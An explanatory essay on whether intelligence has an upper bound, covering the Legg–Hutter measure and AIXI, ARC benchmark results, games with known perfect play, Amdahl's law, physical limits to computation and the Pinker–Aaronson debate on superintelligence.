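Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that also has a highest possible value. They imagine testing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, and adding up the results with more weight on the simpler environments:

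Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, or strictly the rule it uses to choose actions, and Υ (capital upsilon) is its score. An environment, μ, includes the rules for handing out rewards, and Σ means we add up the results for all computable environments. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score can't exceed 1.

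Suppose there are only two environments, each a box with a left and a right button. In each box, the agent makes ten presses and earns 0.1 for each correct one. The left button is always correct in the first box, and the right button is always correct in the second. Suppose also that the shortest programs for these environments are three and five bits long (real ones would be much longer), so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

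An agent that always presses left earns 1 in the first box and nothing in the second, so it scores 0.125. A better agent starts with left and switches to right if the first press earns nothing. It earns 1 in the first box and 0.9 in the second, so it scores 0.125 + 0.028 = 0.153. An agent that starts with right and switches to left if the first press earns nothing scores only 0.144, because its first press fails in the box that carries more weight. No agent can score above 0.153, because nothing before the first press shows which box it has.

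In this tiny world, the agent that starts with left is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which Genewein and colleagues also call Universal AI. The full version treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and initially gives simpler ones more weight, exactly as the score does. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to lower the weight of the hypotheses that predicted something else. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account everything it might learn along the way. AIXI explores without a separate drive to do so, because it tries an unfamiliar button whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by trying the button.

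AIXI is optimal by definition, because it maximises the same sum that Legg and Hutter use to score agents. Other agents can still beat it in some environments. In the second box, for example, AIXI wastes a press, so an agent that always pressed right would do better.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to find out what every possible program predicts. Some programs run forever without predicting anything, and because of the halting problem, no method can identify all of them. K(μ) is uncomputable for the same reason, since a shorter program that hasn't finished yet might still turn out to simulate the environment. Programmers can write approximations that give up after a fixed time, and these improve as the time increases. But Genewein and colleagues note that the computing power the brute-force versions need for each equal step up in intelligence grows very rapidly.

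In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat Legg and Hutter's measure as a continuous scale with Universal AI at the far end. AGI is at roughly the level of the median human and ASI is well above it. Because the scale is continuous, they see no need for an exact threshold between the two. They also find some support in the theory for today's methods. Training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a rough approximation of AIXI's predictor, to which developers would then add planning. They call these arguments incomplete and don't try to place any actual system on the scale.

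Comparing AIXI with a trained language model would be unfair, because AIXI is a learning method that starts with no data. Genewein and colleagues say AIXI should be compared with the model's whole training process, or the trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data. Even then, a specialised system might do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark, since AIXI is certain to do better only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

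One problem with the theory is that the best agent can depend on the choice of programming language. If we wrote the programs for the two boxes in another language, the second might have the shorter program, and the best agent would then start with right. An interpreter of fixed length can translate from one language to the other, so theorists often treat the choice of language as irrelevant in the long run. Genewein and colleagues accept that it may matter in practice. They also mention the criticism that people care about performance in our world, not an average over all computable ones.

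These problems affect where the bound lies more than whether it exists. Once the tasks, their weights and the available information are fixed, there is a limit to how well any agent can do on average, so Chollet's first claim is fairly safe. It is less clear that improvements near the limit must be marginal. For example, Noahpinion mentions, in a different context, the mirrors that Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines. If one of them were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. A mirror ten times as rough would look equally smooth, but it would probably be useless for making the most advanced chips.

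### Eight modes and no ninth

Another argument for a ceiling relies on a complete list of the things that intelligence can do. In this argument, intelligence is the ability to resolve incoherence under constraint, for example when resources are short, information is missing or demands conflict. There are supposed to be exactly eight modes of doing this, each combining a kind of constraint with a way of responding (reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring or reorganisation). More speed and memory would let a machine use the eight modes faster and on larger problems, but wouldn't give it a ninth. A machine that kept improving itself would approach perfect use of the eight modes and could improve no further than that.

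Four responses to three kinds of constraint (on resources, information and structure) make twelve combinations, so the count needs a reason for merging or excluding some of them. The list also depends heavily on how intelligence is defined.

But even if there are exactly eight modes, that doesn't show how well a mind could use them. The rules of chess list every way the pieces can move. Magnus Carlsen and a beginner both choose from that list, and Carlsen wins because he chooses better. The two programs for the travelling salesman problem also use the same few basic operations, but one needs vastly more steps than the other.

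The idea that a mind could use the modes perfectly assumes a best possible performance. The list of modes doesn't show that one exists, how good it would be, or how close people are to it. At most, a complete list would support the range ceiling, by showing that no mind has a kind of thinking that we lack. Even that is doubtful, because it is easy to make a list complete by making its categories broad. For example, every recipe either uses heat or doesn't, but that doesn't show that cooking can't get much better.

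### Optimal for which problems?

Nobody can directly measure how close people are to the bound, because nobody can run AIXI to see how well it does. The evidence has to come from particular tasks, and people may be close to the bound on some and far from it on others.

The choice of tasks matters because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner can outdo others only where the patterns it favours are common. Suppose that each digit in a string of zeros and ones repeats the previous digit nine times out of ten. Someone who always guesses a repeat will be right 90% of the time, which is the best anyone can do, while someone who always guesses a change will be right 10% of the time. If each digit instead differs from the previous one nine times out of ten, the two guessers swap scores. The best possible score is 90% in both cases, but a different guesser achieves it in each.

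Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, uses the theorem to argue against Chollet. Towell accepts that learning from data has an optimum and that humans are close to it on the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a small group or finding the way home. On other kinds of problems, Towell argues, the theorem guarantees that humans are far from the optimum. Towell adds that notebooks can't make up for a small working memory, which bears on whether there are ideas humans can't understand at all.

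Towell is right that "near-optimal" is incomplete without specifying which problems it applies to. But the theorem guarantees less than Towell thinks. Almost all possible problems, like LeCun's visual tasks, have no pattern, so a learner can do well on every problem with a pattern and still have the average the theorem requires by doing badly on problems nobody would want to solve. Chollet had already pointed out in 2019 that the theorem treats all problems as equally likely, which they aren't in our universe because it has particular laws of physics.

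The experiments Chollet describes are better evidence for Towell's conclusion. When people see a small number of points on a flat map, they can find a round trip close to the shortest one, and the time they take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. When they have to find the longest trip instead, they do worse than they would by always going next to the farthest unvisited point. They are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. Chollet's explanation is that people solve such puzzles largely by eye, using parts of the brain that evolved for navigating in two dimensions.

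These experiments mostly measure what people do without instruction. Anyone who learned the rule about the farthest point could apply it at once, so poor performance on a strange task doesn't prove slow learning, though it suggests that people start with very useful assumptions for some tasks and poor ones for others. In 2019 Chollet called human intelligence highly specialised and saw no reason in advance to think human efficiency was an upper bound. His later view is easiest to reconcile with this if he meant that smart people are close to the bound on the kinds of tasks people usually face.

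### AI systems overtake the average player

Chollet designed a test of learning, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only assumptions that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as that objects don't vanish and that some things have goals.

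For years ARC seemed to show how efficiently humans learn. Humans scored about 85% and AI systems scored well below that despite having far more data, which Towell cites as real support for Chollet's view. AI systems have since passed the human score, so that support has gone. ARC Prize's *Results*, published by the organisation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original version in November 2026, 95.8% on its harder successor ARC-AGI-2, and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 at the beginning of September.

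ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on efficiency. Players are given unfamiliar games without instructions and have to discover both the rules and the aim, while testers count their actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation first tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it. At its maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games.

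If the median player takes 100 actions to complete a level and Astra takes 48, the minimum is at most 48, so the median player takes at least twice as many as necessary. Ordinary people are therefore not close to the bound on these games. But Chollet was writing about smart people, and ARC Prize didn't select its players for skill at puzzles. The best players may have come much closer to Astra.

The comparison also leaves out what Astra already knew. Before its first game, it had trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Chollet's formula would count any relevant information in that text among its priors. A person who had absorbed as much about games and puzzles might need fewer actions too. So the result shows that Astra needs less experience of a new game than most people do, but not that it makes better use of all the information it has had.

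Astra's efficiency also depended on how much it could remember. At its high setting, the same model scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests, and 54.8% when it could keep only the notes it chose to carry forward. People are still far ahead on some other kinds of efficiency. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The run in which Astra beat the human baseline cost about $17,000 in total.

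### How far people are from perfect play

In some games, mathematicians or computers have worked out the best moves, so we can see how far people fall short. In draughts, Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost fewer than ten games in over forty years, so at his best he must have been close to perfect.

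Chess has more room above the human level. Programmers have built tables that give the best move in every position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. They started from all possible checkmates and worked backwards to positions one move from mate, then two moves, and so on. Some wins in these tables take more than 500 moves, and grandmasters can see no plan in long stretches of them. Even much simpler endings can be difficult. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with king and queen against king and rook, with a computer defending from such a table. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne hadn't won after 50. He then studied the ending, tried again and captured the rook on his fiftieth move.

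Nobody knows the perfect moves for a whole game of chess, but the ratings show that people play well below that level. Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, while the best programs are rated around 3,600 on separate lists. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but if they were, Carlsen at his peak would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against those programs.

Go programs very quickly became much better than the best humans. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recalls that in 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one, and in 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee by 100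 games to none. Programs could not have improved by that much if the best humans had been near the limit.

These results concern the ceiling on performance at a single task, not on learning. Browne improved a great deal after a little study, and human champions reach their level with a tiny fraction of the practice these programs needed. By Chollet's standard, a grandmaster could be an excellent learner and still lose every game to a machine that had played for the equivalent of thousands of years.

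But chess also causes a problem for the claim that people are near the bound. The rules fit on a page and determine the right move in every position, so an agent with unlimited computing power would play perfectly as soon as it knew them. Grandmasters need thousands of games to learn part of what the rules imply. If the bound depends on information alone, as it does for AIXI, people are far from it in chess, and also in mathematics, where the theorems follow from the axioms. Chollet's second claim is plausible only for a different bound, the best that a learner could do with limited computing power. Nobody has worked out where that bound lies, or how much computing power we should allow when we compare a brain with a data centre.

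### Where luck lowers the ceiling

Outside games and mathematics, the best possible performance is often far from perfect, so it may be closer to what people already achieve. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, nobody can predict more than 60% of the tosses correctly in the long run, and anyone who notices the bias can do as well as a superintelligence by always guessing heads. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, think many important tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools.

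In chaotic systems, better measurement extends forecasts only a little. Suppose a forecaster measures a quantity to within one part in a million and the error doubles every day. After 20 days the error will be as large as the quantity itself. An instrument a thousand times as accurate would add only ten days. A more intelligent forecaster could use the measurements better, but couldn't recover information missing from them.

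Noahpinion suggests that people may be close to the maximum in a few areas, such as judgement based on scattered evidence, and far from it elsewhere. AI has already disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to settle for 87 years. But the blog's author finds that Terence Tao, who seems superhuman at mathematics, sounds like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. The author suspects that AI may never be much better at such choices than the most thoughtful people.

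That may be true of lunch, but it is hard to test because we don't know what the perfect restaurant choices are. Election forecasts can at least be checked against results. If the best human teams and very different AI systems kept making errors of about the same size, and more data and computing power didn't help either, that would be good evidence that they had reached a limit. A tie at one moment would be much weaker evidence. In early 2016, Lee Sedol was close enough to the best Go program to win a game against it, but a year later no human could beat the best program.

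## What speed, memory and copies add

A machine that thinks no better than people can still do things they can't, if it thinks fast enough. For example, a language model might perform 2 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations for every token (a short word or part of a longer one) it writes. Anyone who can add and multiply could do the same arithmetic with a pencil, but at one operation every ten seconds, without breaks, the first token would take about 63,000 years.

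If all eight billion people shared the work, each would have 25 operations to do, and they would finish the fragment in just over four minutes. An answer of 500 fragments would take them about a day and a half. But this assumes that nobody has to wait for anybody else. Most people would spend most of the time waiting, because a language model passes its numbers through a long series of layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before.

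### Computable and feasible

A problem is computable if some program would eventually solve it, and feasible if a program can solve it with the time and memory that somebody might actually have. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers should give feasibility more attention, because almost all the problems people want to solve turn out to be computable. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. Anyone could do the first, and the second is only a longer version of it, but the gap is so vast that Aaronson thinks we have to treat it as a qualitative difference too.

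Many hopeless tasks are searches in which the work grows exponentially, so each small addition to the problem multiplies it. A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who tries one a second can try them all in less than three hours. Each extra dial multiplies the time by ten, so twelve dials would take more than 31,000 years. Working a thousand times as fast would let the thief handle only three more dials in the same time.

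The logician Kurt Gödel described a similar search in a 1956 letter. A computer can find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of a given length by trying every string of symbols that long. There are 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones, and when n is 1,000 this number has 302 digits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. That is too few to go through every string of 400 zeros and ones, which is about fifty typed characters.

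Speed makes much more difference when the number of steps grows slowly as the problem gets larger. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so a computer that is a thousand times faster can multiply numbers about 32 times as long in the same time. Theorists call growth like n² polynomial and usually count it as efficient, but these labels can be misleading. Aaronson points out that a program that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which is exponential growth, would in practice be much faster than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

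A better method can help more than any realistic gain in speed, but researchers can't always tell whether one exists. In 2011 Aaronson wrote that essentially all complexity theorists assume that some problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as large sudokus, can't be solved efficiently. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that one standard logic puzzle of this kind takes exponential time in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis. They also note that many problems that are very hard in the worst case have approximate solutions that are good enough in practice.

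According to the same report, giving an exhaustive search more computing power fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and the breakthroughs have come from programs that search more selectively. Extra speed therefore helps a mind most when it already has a good idea where to look.

### Five advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that digital systems have over brains and that grow as computers improve. The table gives rough sizes for the main ones.

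| Advantage | People | Digital systems |
|---|---|---|
| Component speed | A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second | A processor runs at about two billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second in a nerve | About 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre |
| Working memory | Four to seven items | The text of several books |
| Copying | Some 25 years to raise and train another expert | Minutes or hours for an exact copy, including its memories |
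| Shared learning | About 40 bits a second in speech | Hundreds of billions of bits a second on one network link |

Signal speed limits how large a mind can be. The fastest nerve signals take about a millisecond to cross a brain, and light travels 200 kilometres along an optical fibre in that time. A machine could therefore be spread across data centres in a small country and still exchange messages between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

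*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) accounts for the brain's parallel processing by estimating how much computing power would match the whole brain. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and on the most plausible estimates a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain at any task, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

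In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, could perform around 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that equals the computing power of 400 human brains. Fugaku still couldn't do the work of 400 people because nobody had the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create.

Software is easy to copy. According to an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. A company with an AI that could do the research might run twenty times as many copies within hours by pausing its other computing work, or within weeks by installing more machines. It could also give one copy the equivalent of several lifetimes of practice at a speciality, duplicate that copy to meet demand,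 and stop running the duplicates when demand fell.

Copies can share what they learn more directly than people can. Each copy of a neural network can use its own experience to calculate how the network's internal numbers should change, and all the copies can then apply the average of those changes. But shared experience can leave out information the copies need. For example, if a recording shows the treatments a doctor chose but not the test results used to choose them, a system that learned only from the recording might give the treatments to the wrong patients.

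Copies also help less if they all think alike. If one attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. But if every copy makes the same mistake, 300 attempts are hardly more likely to succeed than one. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy with a computer-checked proof and difficult with a business plan. Human groups benefit from having members with different skills, and Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far a group of near-identical AI systems could benefit in the same way.

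### What a larger memory would do for an expert

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) uses research on human expertise to estimate what machines could add. Experts mostly rely on recognition. An experienced firefighter sees a typical garage fire and knows what to do without comparing options. In an unfamiliar situation, experts run a mental simulation. A firefighter who has to lift someone out of an awkward place might imagine attaching the harness at different points and consider whether each would injure the person.

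The psychologist Gary Klein found that these simulations tend to include no more than about three causes and six steps, and suspected that working memory sets the limit. In one of his examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to forecast how the Polish economy would respond to the end of socialism. The forecast was fairly accurate, although unemployment rose more slowly than expected, probably because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive factories than it had said it would be. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment and didn't simulate anything.

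Computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables. Sotala suggests that an AI with a larger working memory could use everything it knew to build simulations of that size, and correct them when a forecast failed. It could also research several parts of a question at once, with one process keeping track of the whole.

The evidence that this would improve forecasts comes from tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants, whom he calls superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Sotala thinks the superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others, since some of them divided only a few hours a day among many questions. Sotala concludes that modest increases in the size of a simulation could bring large gains. But if the superforecasters considered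 only slightly more factors, they may have done better mainly because they chose and weighed the factors well, in which case their results are better evidence for the value of good judgement than of a large memory.

Sotala also warns against equating working memory with a computer's memory chips. Giving an emulated brain more chips would not let it hold more ideas in mind, because people's working memories may differ mainly in how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information. An engineer would have to change how the emulated brain works, and we don't know how to do that.

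Some skills also depend on feedback that doesn't arrive any sooner for a faster mind. Weather forecasters improve because they soon find out whether it rained. Intelligence analysts may never learn whether they were right, and Sotala cites research finding that experience does little to improve their performance. An analyst who thought a thousand times as fast would still have to wait for events, and would often learn nothing from them. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but sees no reason to think that people are close to them.

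### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued on Aaronson's blog that the concept of general intelligence is meaningless. He wrote that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, so engineers will build better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence. His example was a computer that simulates Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed. Starting with the physics of 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would do a thousand years of thinking at Einstein's peak. Aaronson then added simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, and thousands of copies of them all.

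The example isolates the effect of speed, because the simulation has the same ideas Einstein would have had, only sooner. Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, for instance, Einstein thought that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself, and a faster Einstein would have given the same advice in seconds. Pinker also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times as fast would hardly help.

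Aaronson answered that Pinker had changed the example. The simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the possible theories, plus greater speed. This seems right, because Pinker's argument works against a machine that tries every theory in turn, like the thief with the bicycle lock, and Einstein didn't work that way.

A faster mind does more of what it already does, including making mistakes. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and the existence of atoms, which would probably yield thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a faster Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 in a day and general relativity within a week, but he doubted anyone could say how much more would have followed.

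*Einstein-Years*, a physicist's blog post, draws on the 76 years that Einstein actually lived. He spent his last decades on a unified theory of physics and made no useful progress. The post attributes this to his interests rather than old age. His background and interests suited a particular set of problems, and those interests eventually led him to a theory that wasn't going to work. Any single genius given a thousand years would probably stop making progress in the same way. Physics as a whole kept advancing, though, as other people developed the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, in the past century. So Aaronson's argument works again if the computer simulates a whole population of scientists, with new ones arriving over the years. This would take much more computing power than simulating one Einstein, and a million copies of Einstein would be a poor substitute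 for such a population.

Pinker's best point was that theorists have to wait for data. Particle accelerators and clinical trials take time, and theorists use the results to decide where to look next. Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, and astronomers first tested its prediction about the bending of starlight in May 1919, during an eclipse. To a mind running a thousand times as fast, that wait would have felt like 3,500 years. But theorists sometimes lag far behind the data. Mateus Araújo, another commenter, argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker might have found it 43 years before Einstein did.

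A month later, Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* included an essay in which Pinker explained why he had called superintelligence incoherent. He compared it with "superpower". Anyone can imagine Superman's strength, flight and X-ray vision and would recognise them, but that doesn't mean some advanced physiology exists that produces them all. Pinker argued that IQ doesn't help, because it is like an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good at fencing, but that doesn't show how bodies work or how to build a superathlete.

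Aaronson replied that he calls an idea coherent if we would recognise the thing when we saw it. By that standard a perpetual motion machine is coherent, though presumably impossible. If Pinker meant only that nobody could build a superintelligence, the question was about engineering and biology, and Aaronson saw no reason to think that brains had come close to what physics allows. Brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy. He added that a nineteenth-century sceptic might have ridiculed the idea of one device that plays music, keeps a diary and does difficult calculations.

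Pinker kept to his view. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023) quotes him as saying that the idea is incoherent, "like a 'general machine' is incoherent". The comparison is a poor one for machines that process information, because a universal computer is a general machine. He is right that a mind can be brilliant at physics and naive about politics, and that running it faster won't correct this. But Aaronson's example requires only that a brain can be simulated and that engineers can speed up the simulation, not that intelligence is a single quantity.

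### When part of the work stays slow

Pinker's remark about data has a simple mathematical form. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect if the rest takes as long as before. If f is the fraction of the original time that can't shrink, and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, 95 for thinking and writing and five for laboratory work. If the thinking and writing become a thousand times as fast, they take 16 hours instead of 95 weeks. The laboratory work still takes five weeks, so the whole project becomes about 20 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project no more than 20 times as fast. If laboratory work took up half of the original time, the project would become slightly less than twice as fast.

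The formula assumes a fixed amount of slow work, but a good thinker might be able to reduce it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that more capable researchers could choose better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments. Simulations could replace some of the remaining experiments, but not all, because nobody can simulate weather, living things or economies precisely enough. A laboratory can also run many experiments at once, but trials that have to follow patients for five years will still take five years. People who have to check or approve the work also slow it down.

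Mathematics involves almost no laboratory work, so a fast mind should have close to its full advantage there. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's model proved that in three dimensions a solution to the equations can break down, or develop a singularity, within a finite time. The company began the effort on 1 September and announced the proof a week later. The credit controversy concerns unpublished research by outside mathematicians, so it isn't clear how much of the work behind the result was done in that week.

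Because attempts are cheap, machines can also try problems that people have given up on. According to Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI used an early version of Astra on ten problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade, and spent less than $2,000 on each. The company didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

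Scientific American describes an AI proof that combined methods people had already tried and got slightly more out of them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suspects that a reputation for difficulty keeps experts and students away from some problems that are easier than they look. If so, a machine could solve many of them mainly by trying known methods where few people had been willing to spend the time. These cases suggest that quantity of work alone can produce new mathematics, but they leave open how much further it can go once the neglected easy problems run out.

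### Diminishing returns

Developers can also use computing power to improve a system's answers, by training a larger model or giving the system longer to think. Each improvement usually costs more than the last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in another comment on Aaronson's post, noted that nearly every graph of ability against model size uses a logarithmic scale for size, so each step along the axis multiplies the size by a fixed amount. A model ten times as large is usually only somewhat better. Training costs at the time also grew with the square of the size, so a model 100 times as large would cost 10,000 times as much to train.

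Suppose a system scores 60 on some test and gains five points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Reaching 70 takes 100 times as much, and reaching 80 takes 10,000 times as much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better software, has been growing about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate the system would gain five points a year. If computing power only doubled each year, it would gain 1.5 points a year.

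A small gain on one scale can be a large gain on another. Suppose a chess program gains 40 rating points each time its computing power doubles. Ten doublings multiply the computing power by 1,024 and add 400 points, which is enough to beat the original version in most games. Small gains in accuracy can also have a large effect on long tasks. A system that makes a mistake on 1% of steps will complete a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, it will succeed 90% of the time, although its accuracy on single steps will have risen only from 99% to 99.9%.

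Even if returns diminish within one mind, a developer can still run more minds. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to deny that this would be superintelligence, even though no single system would be above human level. It would combine Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence without needing his third form, quality. They see the central question on this path as whether developers can sustain the growth in computing power for long enough.

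### How far physics allows computers to go

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculates how fast a one-kilogram computer could run. In quantum mechanics, a system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time is shorter when the system has more energy. A computer with average energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Since E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't raise the total, because each component then works more slowly.

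This limit is about 35 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and 29 above the figure Carlsmith thinks is very probably enough. The comparison overstates the gap, because Lloyd counts the simplest logical steps, and one of Carlsmith's arithmetic operations may take thousands of them. Even allowing for this, the gap is more than 25 orders of magnitude.

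This computer is unlikely to be built, because it would have to use all the energy in its own matter for computing. Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach the limit, however ingenious they are. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit a thousandfold for parallel computing and a billionfold for computing one step after another. The paper also considers a more realistic computer that stores information in atomic nuclei. Working one step at a time, it could perform at most about 10³⁹ operations a second, still 24 orders of magnitude above the central estimate for the brain.

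Heat sets a much lower limit for computers that work as today's do. They constantly erase information, and erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. On the 20 or so watts that a brain uses, a computer could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each arithmetic operation erased 2,000 bits, that would allow about 3,500 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much power as a brain, so at this limit it could match about 17 billion brains, roughly twice the number of people alive. Lloyd notes that this limit isn't absolute, because computers can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything.

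Physics therefore allows enormous quantitative advantages over people, but a search that grows exponentially with the size of the problem would quickly exhaust them. Each ten-digit dial added to a bicycle lock multiplies the number of combinations by ten, so a thief who worked 10³⁵ times as fast could open a lock with only 35 more dials in the same time.

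## Whether there is a difference in kind beyond human thought

A locksmith who can feel a faint click when a dial reaches the right digit doesn't need the thief's speed. She can set the dials one at a time, so twelve dials take her at most 120 tries instead of a trillion. But the thief could learn her method in five minutes. The strongest claim about superintelligence is that it could grasp some ideas that no human could, even with unlimited time, full notes and a patient teacher.

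An idea is beyond human thought only if people couldn't grasp it even with a teacher and unlimited time. Calculus doesn't qualify, because although nobody had it in 1600, students now learn it at seventeen. Neither does an idea that would merely take longer than a lifetime to learn. A person has grasped an idea if they can say why it is true and use it on a case the teacher never mentioned. Someone who carries out every step without seeing what the steps add up to, like Searle in the Chinese room, hasn't grasped it.

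Bostrom makes a weaker claim about quality superintelligence. He thinks it could solve problems that are, "for all practical purposes", beyond the direct reach of fast minds and large groups. An idea that took a human ten thousand years of lessons to understand would be out of reach in Bostrom's sense, but it would count against the strict claim because the human could eventually understand it.

### Chimpanzees and people

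The usual argument for a difference in kind is an analogy with animals. Bostrom describes quality superintelligence as at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He argues that speed and numbers don't fully explain our lead over these animals. Some whales and elephants probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. Chimpanzees and dolphins don't come close to human reasoning even after intensive training, whereas small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have most of the distinctively human abilities. Bostrom concludes that much of the difference comes from particular features of the human brain. He admits in a note that even an isolated band has inherited its language and techniques from many earlier generations, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the brain's contribution from culture's.

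Bostrom also points to people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise or hum a simple tune but are normal in most other ways. If a talent can depend on dedicated circuits in the brain, there may be talents that no human has because nobody has the circuits. He suggests that a new set of circuits as useful as the ones for language would make us superintelligent.

But someone with amusia can still study acoustics, read a score and learn why composers resolve one chord into another. They lack an experience and a skill, but it is less clear that there is any explanation they can't understand. Language is a better example for Bostrom, since a creature without it can't follow any explanation.

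Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, compare humans with chimpanzees in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree with critics that intelligence isn't a single quantity and can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still a "clear and qualitative gap" between us and chimpanzees. They conclude that a similar gap could open between AI systems and us.

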